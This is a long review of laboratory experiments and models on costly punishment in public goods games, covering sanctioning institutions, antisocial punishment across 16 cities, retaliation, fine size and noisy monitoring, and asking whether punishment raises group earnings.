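In the cultural-selection story, people move towards groups that punish because those groups are richer. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in an experiment published in 2006. They had 84 people play thirty rounds in seven populations of twelve. Each round, every player chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then played a public goods game with whoever had made the same choice. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone or to give someone 1. After each round, all twelve saw what everyone in both groups had contributed and earned.

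Each player received 20 units for the public goods game and another 20 for the sanctioning stage. Players ended a round with 40 units each if no one contributed or sanctioned anyone, and with 52 each if everyone contributed fully and no one punished.

At first, only 37% of players chose the group with sanctions. They contributed more than those in the other group, 12.7 units against 7.3, but earned less, 38.1 against 44.4. The gap in earnings was wider for free-riders, who earned 30.2 units in the group with sanctions and 49.7 in the group without. Much of the early enforcing came from a small minority, the roughly 13% of all players who joined the sanctioning group immediately, contributed at least 15 units and punished low contributors.

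From round five on, a high contributor in the sanctioning group earned more than a free-rider in the other group. Players moved accordingly, and by the last round 93% were in the sanctioning group, contributing an average of 19.4 of their 20 units.

Newcomers' behavior is the best evidence that the threat of fines was itself working. When players switched to the sanctioning group, 80% raised their contribution at once, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything, before anyone in the new group had a chance to fine them.

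The direct effect of fines, by contrast, looks too small to explain such a fast recovery. Gürerk estimates that a player contributed about 0.44 units more in the next round for each punishment point received. With a multiplier of 1.6, that adds about 0.27 units to the group's earnings per round. If the increase lasted and nobody else changed their behaviour, a point would take fifteen rounds to make up the 4 units it destroyed. The rest of the gain must have come largely from people who contributed more without having received that fine, or from cooperatively inclined members who now felt safe to contribute.

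The experiment also supports the claim that punishers are at only a small disadvantage. Of the players who switched to the sanctioning group, 63% started punishing immediately, although they could have left this to others. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as high contributors who didn't. The gap was less than one unit a round, so conformity only had to offset a small loss in earnings.

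Players in this experiment could also give rewards, so punishment alone might not explain the results. Gürerk therefore tested the two separately. A group that could only punish did as well as one with both options, while cooperation in a group that could only reward started fairly high and then decayed. In another version, players who were told how earlier participants had fared in the punishment-only game were less reluctant to join, reached full cooperation sooner and lost less to punishment. This fits the idea of an investment in credibility, since people who already believe the threat don't need an expensive demonstration.

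Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Their table of results lets us compare average earnings in the two groups early and late. In the last two columns, a minus sign means players in the sanctioning group earned less.

| Laboratory | Share choosing sanctions in the last round | Earnings difference per round, before round 5 | Earnings difference per round, after round 5 |
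|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 92.9% | −5.9 | +5.8 |
| Bologna | 81.3% | −7.8 | +2.7 |
| Nuremberg | 88.2% | −3.4 | +5.1 |
| Oxford | 63.9% | −6.7 | +3.0 |
| Utrecht | 91.7% | −4.8 | +5.0 |
| Valencia | 91.7% | −6.7 | +2.3 |
| Warsaw | 83.3% | −7.3 | +3.1 |
| Zurich | 96.5% | −4.5 | +7.2 |

In every laboratory, earnings with sanctions were lower than without them in the early rounds and higher later, although Valencia's advantage after round five was not statistically significant. Five laboratories met all the replication criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw did not, because earnings in the last round were not significantly higher with sanctions. In Oxford, too few players had also chosen sanctions.

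The time needed to recover early losses varied widely. In Zurich, a member of the sanctioning group lost about 18 units over the first four rounds and more than made them up in three later rounds. In Valencia, members earned about 4.5 units less per round before round ten and 3.5 more after it. At that rate, they would not have caught up until about round 22. An experimenter who stopped after ten rounds would probably have reported a gain in Zurich and a loss in Valencia, even though the rules were the same.

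These comparisons make punishment look better because willing contributors moved to the sanctioning group and left the other group to the free-riders, whose earnings after round five averaged only 41 to 43 units. A group that had kept its contributors might have done better. If its members contributed 7.5 of their 20 units, as Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups did without punishment, they would earn 44.5 each. The sanctioning groups in Bologna and Valencia averaged less than that after round five, and those in Oxford and Warsaw only slightly more. This benchmark is rough, since Fehr and Gächter's groups had four members and the groups in the choice experiment had up to twelve. Still, the choice experiment is better evidence that people will move to groups that punish than that punishment makes every such group richer.

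### When early losses reduce later contributions

In all of these experiments, members received the same new endowment each round. Someone who lost most of their earnings to fines in round one could still contribute 20 tokens in round two. Rockenbach and Wolff object that real groups often lack this protection. A hunter who beats a lazy companion may leave both of them weaker for the next day's hunt, which then brings in less food and weakens them further. Punishment tends to be heaviest at the start, when a growing group has the most to lose from it.

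They built a game in which earnings carry over. Four players start with 20 tokens each, and each player starts every later round with what they had at the end of the previous one plus 2 tokens. The pot is still multiplied by 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, the group's wealth grows by at least 60% a round, so each token destroyed at the end of round one leaves the group with about 7,600 fewer at the end of round twenty.

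But carrying earnings over magnifies the benefit of punishment as well as its cost. A group that contributes half its wealth each round grows by 30%, and one that contributes 80% grows by 48%. Suppose punishment destroys a fifth of a group's wealth in round one, then raises contributions from 50% to 80% without further fines. Ignoring the 2 extra tokens, after two more rounds the group is ahead of one that never punished and kept contributing 50%. So whether the objection succeeds depends on how members use punishment, and theory alone can't settle that.

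Rockenbach and Wolff ran twenty rounds with nine groups that could punish and nine that could not. Final wealth did not differ significantly between the two. On average, slightly higher contributions made up for what punishment cost. This counts against the claim that a long horizon reliably makes punishment profitable, and also against the harshest version of the objection, since no group's wealth shrank. With only nine groups on each side, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

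The groups that could punish differed widely. In some, every member who contributed at least as much as the others' average punished in the first round. Retaliation against punishers was more likely in these groups in the following rounds. Groups with such retaliation tended to end up poorer, although this link fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.063). One group contributed a large share of its wealth in most rounds and still finished as poor as the second-worst group without punishment. Another hardly punished until the last two rounds and did about as well as the middle group without punishment.

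Rockenbach and Wolff conclude that the amount of punishment matters. In groups that avoided heavy punishment in the first round, punished members later contributed more, and larger fines led to larger increases. In the other groups, fines had only about a third of that effect. First-round contributions predicted a group's final wealth only when members could not punish. So a group with a poor start could recover if its members punished patiently. Researchers would need to assign mild or heavy early punishment at random to know whether patience caused the recovery, because members who punish gently may also be easier to cooperate with.

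The cost of punishment may also have weakened the threat in later rounds, because it rose steeply with the size of the fine. Taking 3 tokens cost the punisher about 1, taking 30 cost 23.5, and taking 100 cost 533. Fining a member with 1,000 tokens just a tenth of their wealth would therefore have cost the punisher 533 tokens. Rockenbach and Wolff chose these costs to reflect how hard it is for a weak person to punish a powerful one. But the investment argument requires the threat to stay believable as the group prospers, and in this game the threat became more expensive to carry out as members grew richer.

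## How punishing cooperators lowers earnings

The argument that punishment raises net earnings in lasting groups depends on fines falling mainly on free-riders. But members can also fine people who contributed as much as they did, or more, and those people may conclude that contributing won't protect them from fines. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, attributed the small or missing net gains in earlier experiments to misdirected punishment and the cost of punishing.

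### The same game in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the common four-player game. Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The rules were the same in every city, and the students were similar in age and mostly middle-class, so differences between the cities probably don't come from the procedure or the kind of person who took part.

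Students punished free-riders in every city, and how heavily they did so varied only slightly between cities. Antisocial punishment, meaning fines on people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more, varied far more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities it was as heavy as the punishment of free-riders. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed when punishment was possible, with a correlation of −0.90. Compared with the game without punishment, contributions rose at least weakly significantly in 11 cities but not in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

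The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment. The fourth column applies the earnings formula to average contributions. It gives the number of points a group could assign over ten rounds before fees and fines cancelled the gain from higher contributions. The last column comes from Fu and Putterman's reanalysis of the same data in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* It shows how many more tokens people contributed in the next round for each point they had received from a higher contributor.

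| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Points the gain could cover, per group | Extra tokens per point received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 52 | 1.64 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 55 | 0.96 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | 49 | 1.47 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | 35 | 1.18 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | 41 | 1.33 |
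| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | 32 | 1.33 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 37 | 1.20 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 41 | 0.87 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | 14 | 0.71 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 12 | 0.96 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | none | 0.50 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | none | 0.53 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | none | 0.37 |

In Riyadh, Athens and Muscat, contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without, so every punishment point was a net loss. In Dnipropetrovsk, two points in ten rounds were enough to cancel the gain from higher contributions. Boston's groups could punish much more before cancelling their gain, because the rise in contributions from 9.3 to 18.0 tokens added 5.2 tokens per member per round before fees and fines.

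### What happened to earnings

Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019), in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, ran regressions on the same data. Their results imply that members earned an average of about 25.3 tokens a round without punishment and 21.4 with it. On the normalized scale, earnings fell from 0.44 to 0.11, even though average contributions rose from about 9 tokens to about 13. For earnings to fall that much, the average group must have assigned roughly 65 punishment points over ten rounds, more than higher contributions could offset in any of the 16 cities.

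Herrmann reports that earnings in the richest and poorest cities differed by more than 250 percentage points. No city could average more than 32 tokens a round, so if the difference is measured relative to the poorest city's earnings, students there earned less than 13 tokens a round, compared with the 20 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

Earnings with punishment also improved over time. A straight line fitted to the results rises from about 18.8 tokens in round one to 24.1 in round nine, though earnings fell to 20.4 in the last round. A longer game might therefore have produced higher earnings on average, as defenders of punishment would expect. It would probably have helped less in the roughly half of cities where contributions stayed at their first-round level.

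Bruhin and colleagues used a statistical model to group students by how they punished, so they could measure how much of the loss was associated with antisocial punishment. They found that about 65% of students punished only free-riders, while about 35% also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had themselves. Members earned 25.49 tokens a round in groups with none of these antisocial punishers and 15.00 in groups made up entirely of them.

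Groups with four antisocial punishers were probably rare, so the regression over all groups is more reliable. Each additional antisocial punisher was associated with a loss of 3.15 tokens per member per round, or 12.6 for the group, after accounting for what the same group had earned without punishment.

The groups with no antisocial punishers earned 25.49 tokens, almost exactly the average for the game without punishment. The comparison is rough, because these groups may have earned more or less than that average in their own earlier games. But it suggests that well-aimed punishment only about broke even over ten rounds, and that antisocial punishment turned this into a heavy loss.

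The two types are less distinct than they sound. When Bruhin and colleagues classified students separately for each half of the game, 76% kept the same type, but most of those were students who punished only free-riders. Only 153 of the 314 students classed as antisocial punishers in the first five rounds were still in that class in the last five. The classification also misses some antisocial punishment. Athens and Istanbul together had the second-highest spending on it of the six cultural regions, although only 24% of their students were classed as antisocial punishers.

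### Three ways in which groups lose

Antisocial punishment directly lowers a group's earnings by destroying tokens. Groups in cities where it was common still had to pay for fining free-riders too. Antisocial fines can also continue when everyone contributes everything, because members can still fine others who contributed just as much.

Cooperators may also contribute less after being fined. Fu and Putterman estimate that members who had contributed at least the group average cut their next contribution by 0.37 tokens for each punishment point they received from someone who had contributed no more than they had. That cut lowers the group's earnings by only 0.2 tokens a round, compared with the 4 tokens destroyed by the point itself. But the estimate covers only the target's reaction in the next round, so it leaves out members who contributed little from the start because they expected that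 contributing wouldn't protect them.

Herrmann's comparison of whole groups can capture some of that wider effect. It relates a group's average contribution in rounds two to ten to its average punishment, holding first-round contributions constant. When the average punishment of free-riders was one point higher, members contributed 0.52 tokens more. When average antisocial punishment was one point higher, they contributed 2.25 tokens less, or 1.26 less when comparing only groups in the same city. Before subtracting the tokens that the points destroy, this amounts to an earnings gain of 0.3 tokens per member per round from punishing free-riders, and a loss of 1.35 or 0.75 tokens from antisocial punishment.

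Finally, free-riders may stop responding to fines. In all but one city, people who had contributed less than the group average and been fined for it raised their next contribution. The increase was significant in only 11 cities, and it was much smaller where antisocial punishment was common (the correlation between antisocial punishment and the increase per punishment point was −0.87).

The incentives could explain this. In Boston, a student who contributed 11 to 20 tokens less than another group member received an average of 2.74 points from that member. A student who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything could therefore expect to lose about 25 tokens to fines. Contributing all 20 tokens would have cost that student only 12, because 8 would come back as the student's share of the pot. If the others fined full contributors as heavily as free-riders, contributing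 would still cost 12 tokens but would no longer reduce the fines.

The last column of the table probably overstates the effect of fines, because low contributors tend to move towards the group average even if nobody punishes them. After accounting for whether a member was the highest or lowest contributor in the group, Fu and Putterman estimated that a point from a higher contributor raised the target's next contribution by 0.92 tokens in the eight cities with the least antisocial punishment and by 0.33 in the other eight. If the increase lasted and nobody else reacted, a point would pay for itself after about seven rounds in the first eight cities and about twenty in the others. So in a ten-round game, even a correctly aimed fine could not pay for itself through its target's response in the cities with more antisocial punishment.

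Antisocial punishment may not have caused this weaker response. Herrmann suggests that students in some cities may have felt less ashamed when fined for contributing little. In that case, fining free-riders would work poorly there even if nobody fined cooperators.

### Whether antisocial punishment causes the losses

Antisocial punishment destroys tokens even if nobody reacts to it. Whether it also causes low contributions is doubtful, because the evidence comes from comparing cities and groups that differed in many other ways. Low contributions could equally lead to quarrels and misplaced fines.

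The strongest reason for doubt comes from the first round with punishment, when students contributed before anyone had been punished. Contributions in that round were already lower in cities where students later spent more on antisocial punishment (correlation −0.78). These students may have foreseen how others would use the fines, or something else about them may have made them both contribute less and punish cooperators.

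A general unwillingness to cooperate probably doesn't explain why cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions when punishment was possible. If it did, those cities should also have had low contributions without punishment. But when the cities are ranked by antisocial punishment, the correlation with contributions in the game without punishment is only about 0.1. Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston until punishment became possible, and then about half as much. Melbourne had the lowest contributions without punishment and the largest increase with it.

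Social norms are a more plausible common cause of antisocial punishment and low contributions. Herrmann used surveys of how people in each country judged tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Antisocial punishment was heavier where people condemned these less, and also where the rule of law was weaker. If students from such countries expect less of strangers, they might contribute less under threat of punishment for reasons unrelated to the fines they receive.

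Comparing groups within a city removes much of this problem, because the students share a country and its institutions. The estimated effect of antisocial punishment then falls from −2.25 to −1.26 but remains clearly significant. Nearly half of the original effect therefore reflects differences between cities, whatever caused them, and the rest appears among students of the same university. Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010), in *Culture and cooperation*, also found that contributions varied more between groups within a region than between regions. When participants could punish, the six cultural regions accounted for 21% of the variation in contributions, up from 4% without punishment, and differences between groups within a region accounted for another 35%.

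According to Gächter and colleagues, the game without punishment always came first, so part of the change between the games could come from experience or from grudges carried over from the first game, rather than from punishment. Since the order was the same everywhere, it can't explain why results in Boston and Muscat diverged unless students in the two cities reacted differently to the first game.

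In a meta-analysis of other experiments, Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment promotes cooperation more in societies where people trust one another. This makes it less likely that the pattern across the 16 cities was a fluke, but it also relies on comparing societies. A better test would randomly assign students in one city to groups and block fines on above-average contributors in half of the groups.

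Antisocial punishment seems likely to lower contributions to some extent, since the relation holds after controlling for first-round contributions and for the city. The size of the effect is less certain than the −0.90 correlation suggests.

### When an antisocial fine raises contributions

Some antisocial punishment may be meant to make its target contribute more. Herrmann found that in most cities it was lighter the more the target had contributed, which fits this motive. Thöni (2014), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, suggests a different motive, that some punishers don't want to earn less than members who leave the cost of punishing to others.

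The targets didn't know who had fined them, so they could compare their contribution only with those of the rest of the group, not with the punisher's. Suppose four members contribute 2, 5, 14 and 19 tokens, and the one who gave 2 fines the one who gave 5. The fine counts as antisocial, but its target, who gave half the average of 10, could reasonably take it as a complaint from one of the two high contributors.

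Fu and Putterman found that when below-average contributors received a punishment point from someone who had contributed no more than they had, they raised their next contribution by 0.23 tokens on average. In the eight least antisocial cities the increase was 0.93, about the same as after a point from a higher contributor. Only punishing members at or above the average lowered contributions. Anyone who judges punishers, whether people or AI agents, by whom they punish therefore has to decide whether to compare the target's contribution with the punisher's or with the group average.

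In the eight more antisocial cities, 12% of all opportunities to punish involved a target who had contributed less than average and a potential punisher who had contributed no more than the target, compared with 6% in the other cities. Students in the more antisocial cities punished in 28.5% of these cases, compared with 16.5% elsewhere. Some of the punishment counted in the −0.90 correlation was therefore pushing contributions up.

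Antisocial punishment was still expensive. An increase of 0.23 tokens in the target's contribution adds 0.14 to the group's earnings each round, so a punishment point would need almost thirty rounds to recover its cost if the target's response were the only benefit. The mislabelled cases weaken the claim that antisocial punishment always discourages cooperation, but they barely reduce its cost in a ten-round game.

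### Antisocial punishment in evolutionary models

Evolutionary theorists had mostly left antisocial punishment out of their models. To explain how costly punishment could spread when punishers were still rare, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, let people in their model stay out of the joint project.

In this kind of model, a person can contribute to a common pot, free-ride, or stay out and live on a small fixed income. Strategies that earn more become more common. Free-riders displace contributors until hardly anyone contributes, and then staying out earns more than taking part. Once most people stay out, the remaining groups are small, so each contributor gets back a larger share of what they put in and contributing can become profitable again. This cycle gives contributors who also punish free-riders repeated chances to become common, and once they are,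 it is hard for free-riders to return.

The result assumes that only contributors punish, which the experiments contradict. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, dropped this assumption. In their model, contributors, free-riders and those who opt out of the game can all punish members of any of the three groups. Punishment then no longer increases cooperation, because it gives contributors no particular advantage. Free-riders can keep contributors out by fining them, just as contributors can keep out free-riders, and those who opt out can defend their position in the same way.

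Rand had reached a similar result with other co-authors in 2010, in a model where players on a grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Antisocial punishment could stop a few cooperators from spreading through a population of defectors. This held under one rule for replacing players, in which those with low payoffs are more likely to die and their neighbours compete for the empty place.

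García and Traulsen replied in 2012 that the conclusion of the 2011 model depends on who can punish cooperators. If free-riders can punish them but people who stay out can't, selection favours cooperation again. The disagreement is then about whether outsiders can hurt participants, which probably varies by setting. A farmer who refuses to join an irrigation scheme may still be able to damage its canals, while someone who never joins an online project may have no way to reach its members. The 16-city experiment can't settle this, because nobody in it could stay out.

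The models also treat fining contributors as a strategy that helps free-riders or outsiders persist, but most antisocial punishers in the experiment fined free-riders as well. *Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) found only a weak relation in the same data between how much people contributed and whether they punished. So the students don't seem to have split into cooperators and free-riders who fined each other.

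In these models, selection favors members who earn more than others, whether or not the group gets richer. A member who pays 1 token to take 3 from a cooperator gains 2 tokens relative to that person, though both end up poorer. This could help explain why antisocial punishment persists despite its cost. It also poses a problem for the theory that competition between groups sustains punishment, because over ten rounds in these 16 cities the average group earned less with punishment than without it.

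## Whether the gain survives retaliation and mistaken observation

The fifty-round groups of Gächter, Renner and Sefton gained from punishment under favourable conditions, in which nobody could find out who had fined them and everyone saw exactly what the others had contributed. Outside a laboratory, people often know who punished them and can retaliate, and they sometimes blame someone who did a fair share. Later experiments removed these conditions one at a time, and each time most or all of the gain from ordinary fines disappeared, although the samples were small.

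### When members can punish back

Engelmann and Nikiforakis had 30 groups of four play the common game for 30 rounds. Ten groups could not punish, ten had one anonymous punishment stage per round, and ten could punish almost without restriction. In these last groups, members kept the same identification number throughout and saw who had punished whom. Another punishment stage followed whenever someone assigned a point, unless members had too little left to continue.

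Members could retaliate at once, wait for a later round, or fine someone for not punishing. They could also punish a member whose earnings stood at zero, including one who had spent everything on fines.

| Average per member per round | No punishment | Standard punishment | Unrestricted punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, rounds 1–15 | 5.89 | 12.33 | 12.74 |
| Contribution, rounds 16–30 | 4.45 | 14.76 | 12.53 |
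| Points assigned, rounds 1–15 | none | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Points assigned, rounds 16–30 | none | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Earnings, rounds 1–15 | 23.53 | 23.55 | 23.45 |
| Earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.67 | 27.69 | 24.34 |

In the first half, both kinds of punishment roughly broke even. Higher contributions added about 4 tokens per member per round, and fees and fines destroyed about as much.

The results of the two versions diverged in the second half. Under standard punishment, higher contributions added 6.19 tokens per member per round and punishment destroyed 1.17, for a net gain of 5.02. Under unrestricted punishment, higher contributions added 4.85 tokens and punishment destroyed 3.18, for a net gain of 1.67. Higher fees and fines accounted for about 60% of the gap, and lower contributions for the rest.

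Under standard punishment, members assigned about 70% fewer points in the second half than in the first, as the investment argument predicts. When they could retaliate, the drop was only about 25%. Over all 30 rounds, standard punishment raised earnings by 2.5 tokens per round, close to the 3.0 in the fifty-round experiment, so the design could reproduce the original gain.

The working paper lists average earnings over the whole experiment as 23.00 with unrestricted punishment and 23.10 without punishment. The 23.00 looks like a misprint for 23.90, which is both the average of the experiment's two halves and the result of calculating earnings from contributions and points. With that correction, members who could retaliate earned about 0.8 tokens more per round than those who could not punish.

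Neither that advantage nor the difference in earnings between the two kinds of punishment is close to statistically significant. With ten groups in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain. Engelmann and Nikiforakis expect their result to hold over longer horizons, but groups with unrestricted punishment had their largest lead over groups without punishment in the last five rounds, earning 3.2 tokens more per round (p = 0.15). In the five rounds before that, they earned slightly less than groups without punishment.

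The dip came mostly from feuds in two groups. In one, all four members were contributing 20 tokens by round 18. In round 19, one member contributed only 9, which cost the group 6.6 tokens. Another member responded with 27 punishment points, spending nearly everything they had earned that round and destroying 108 tokens. Everyone contributed 20 again in round 20, but the punished member retaliated with 10 points, destroying another 40 tokens. The feud lasted until round 24, with very heavy punishment but full contributions, so the group would have looked like a model one to anyone who checked only contributions.

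Engelmann and Nikiforakis reached the same conclusion when they used median earnings, which a few feuding groups affect less, so feuds do not fully explain the result. They also found that free-riders received significantly less first-stage punishment when retaliation was possible, perhaps because some members feared revenge. Even so, contributions in the first half were as high as under standard punishment.

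The experiment cannot show which change mattered. Members of the unrestricted groups could punish repeatedly, recognise one another from round to round and see who had punished. They also started with 125 tokens to cover losses, compared with 25 in the standard version, and might have spent more freely as a result.

Anonymity may change the timing of retaliation rather than prevent it. A low contributor who expects a fine but will not know who imposed it can fine the high contributors in the same stage. In a game that allowed several successive punishment stages, Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found no evidence of antisocial punishment in the first. They infer that most antisocial punishment in ordinary experiments is pre-emptive retaliation. If so, some of the tokens that members destroyed by fining cooperators in the 16-city experiment were already lost to retaliation, even though nobody there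 could identify a punisher.

In the game where earnings carried over from round to round, Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) found that free riding spread in groups that never punished. These groups' long-term results were as disappointing as those of groups in which heavy early fines provoked retaliation.

### How large the fine must be

A fine larger than the usual 3 tokens might deter free-riders sooner and leave less to punish. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, tested this by varying the fine from 1 to 4 tokens while keeping the fee at 1. In their experiment, 120 people played ten rounds of the common game in fixed groups of four, with six groups for each version. Punishment was anonymous, and players could not retaliate.

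The table gives averages over all ten rounds. The middle columns are calculated from the total number of points that members assigned.

| Fine per point | Contribution | Points per member per round | Extra tokens contributed per point | Extra tokens needed to break even | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.69 | none | – | – | 22.81 |
| 1 | 8.05 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 22.33 |
| 2 | 11.83 | 1.07 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 23.90 |
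| 3 | 15.87 | 0.84 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 26.15 |
| 4 | 17.03 | 0.43 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 28.09 |

With a fine of 1, groups never made up their early losses. With a fine of 2, their total earnings overtook those of groups without punishment only in the last two rounds. With a fine of 3, they did so in round seven, and with a fine of 4, in round four. Only fines of 3 and 4 produced a statistically significant gain. This is why other researchers could cite the study both for and against punishment.

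Each point destroyed more tokens as the fine rose, but members assigned fewer points, 300 in total when the fine was 1 and 102 when it was 4. As a result, the largest fine destroyed the least, about 2.1 tokens per member per round compared with 3.4 for a fine of 3. Members had fewer free-riders to punish, because three-quarters of all contributions in the last two rounds were the full 20 tokens. As far as anyone can tell, they were not going easier on free-riders to protect the group's earnings.

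A fine of 3 does not guarantee a gain. It produced the lowest earnings in Egas and Riedl's short games between strangers. It also lowered earnings in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's ten-round games, where groups stayed together as they did here. Chance could explain part of the difference, since groups with a fine of 3 in this experiment averaged anywhere from 22.3 to 28.9 tokens per round. In the games Alsobay and colleagues compared, the ratio of fine to fee predicted little about punishment's effect on earnings.

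People can also use larger fines for revenge. Nikiforakis and Normann did not test larger fines together with retaliation, but they cite an experiment by Nikiforakis in which people could punish their punishers in a second stage. Cooperation fell significantly, and efficiency was lower than in a game without punishment.

### When contributions are sometimes misreported

Members who never retaliate can still punish the wrong person. Ambrus and Greiner, in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied this with 339 students in Sydney. They used the fifty-round game of Gächter, Renner and Sefton, but each member had to contribute either all 20 tokens or none.

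In half of the versions, members saw one another's choices correctly. In the other half, each contribution had a 10% chance of being shown as no contribution, while free-riding was always shown correctly. The errors did not affect earnings from the pot, and participants knew how often they occurred.

Ambrus and Greiner combined each kind of record with no punishment, standard punishment or severe punishment. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token. Under standard punishment, a point took 3 tokens from the target, and fines could not exceed what the target had earned from that round's public goods game. Under severe punishment, a point took 6 tokens, and fines had no such limit.

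| Record of contributions | Punishment | Contribution | Points per member per round | Lost to fees and fines (calculated) | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.59 | none | none | 22.80 |
| Accurate | Standard | 12.40 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 23.66 |
| Accurate | Severe | 17.61 | 0.48 | 3.4 | 25.45 |
| With errors | None | 4.04 | none | none | 22.02 |
| With errors | Standard | 9.60 | 1.45 | 5.7 | 19.10 |
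| With errors | Severe | 16.04 | 0.65 | 4.5 | 23.48 |

When records were accurate, earnings rose with the size of the fine, as Nikiforakis and Normann had also found. But only severe punishment produced a statistically significant gain over no punishment. The gain from standard punishment was 0.9 tokens per round, much less than in the original fifty-round experiment.

With errors, standard punishment raised contributions, which added 2.8 tokens per member per round, but the punishment itself destroyed 5.7, so earnings fell by 2.9. Members ended up with 19.10 tokens, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

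A longer game would probably not have helped. Under standard punishment with errors, contributions were lower in rounds 31–50 than in rounds 11–30, and net earnings did not change significantly. Members did better under severe punishment, earning 1.5 tokens more than those who could not punish, but that difference was not significant. Ambrus and Greiner therefore describe a U-shaped relation between the severity of punishment and earnings, which fall with a moderate fine and recover with a severe one.

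The left side of the U is less certain than their abstract suggests. Standard punishment significantly reduces earnings in a regression on individual earnings, but a simpler comparison of group averages shows no significant loss (p = 0.32). There is better evidence that errors reduce earnings in groups with standard punishment (p = 0.024). Errors had no significant effect on earnings in groups that could not punish.

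An error rate of 10% can do so much damage because it prevents punishment from dying out. If members punish according to the record, the errors reduce the difference between a free-rider's expected fines and a contributor's by only a tenth. But in a group of three where everyone contributes, at least one record will be wrong in 27% of rounds, or about 13 or 14 rounds in fifty. Each time, the others must either fine someone who probably contributed or let an apparent free-rider off.

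The record also becomes less informative as cooperation improves. Suppose one contribution in ten is wrongly recorded as nothing. If members contribute half the time, 1,000 decisions will include 500 cases of free riding and produce 50 false records, so only 9% of the bad records are false. If members contribute 95% of the time, there will be 50 cases of free riding and 95 false records, so about two-thirds of the bad records are false. A punisher who follows the record in the same way in both groups can therefore satisfy the target criterion in the first and mostly violate it in the second.

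The groups' histories fit this explanation. With accurate records, groups that contributed fully at both the start and the end did not punish. With errors in the records and standard punishment, no group contributed fully at both points. With errors and severe punishment, some groups did, but they continued to punish a little.

Members also punished more harshly when the record could be wrong. Under standard punishment, those recorded as free-riders received 2.24 points per round, compared with 1.34 when the record was accurate, and those recorded as contributors received 0.41 rather than 0.21.

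Being fined made contributors less likely to contribute in the next round and free-riders more likely to. Fines discouraged contributors less when their record had been wrong, perhaps because they understood that the punisher had made an honest mistake. Contributors fined despite a correct record could not explain the fine that way.

Severe fines gave people a stronger reason to contribute. Contributing cost a member 10 tokens that round, net of the share returned from the pot. With observation errors, the average free-rider lost about 5 tokens more to fines than the average contributor under standard punishment, and about 7.6 more under severe punishment. Neither difference covers the 10 tokens, but these averages include groups that had stopped cooperating. Members could also contribute to avoid further fines or to keep others contributing. The severe version both doubled the fine and removed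 the limit on losses, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Groups might try to protect contributors by requiring several members to agree before anyone is fined. Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017), in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, tested this rule in a game where members could mistake contributors for free-riders and vice versa, and found that it did not promote cooperation. Requiring agreement should make mistaken fines rarer, but it also makes deserved fines harder to impose. And if all members rely on the same faulty record, their agreement is no better evidence than one member's judgment.

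### When the size of the fine is uncertain

Members who correctly identify a free-rider may still not know how much harm their punishment will do. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, had 320 people from 41 countries play online in groups of four. Each person received 10 coins per round, and the experimenters doubled the pot. Members saw accurate contributions, and each coin spent on punishment took an average of 3 from the target.

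In the control groups, the fine was always 3 coins. In the others, a computer drew it at random between 2 and 4, between 1 and 5, or between 0 and 6. With the widest range, a punisher who paid 1 coin had a one-in-six chance of taking less than 1 coin from the target, and the same chance of taking more than 5. People who cared only about their average earnings would have had no reason to behave differently from one group to another.

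But average earnings fell from 10.1 coins per round in the control groups to 5.6 in the groups with the widest range. Members spent 2.8 coins per round on punishment instead of 1.95, which implies that fees and fines destroyed 11.2 coins rather than 7.8. Combined with the earnings, these figures imply that contributions fell from about 7.9 coins to 6.8. Roughly three-quarters of the loss therefore came from additional punishment, and the rest from lower contributions.

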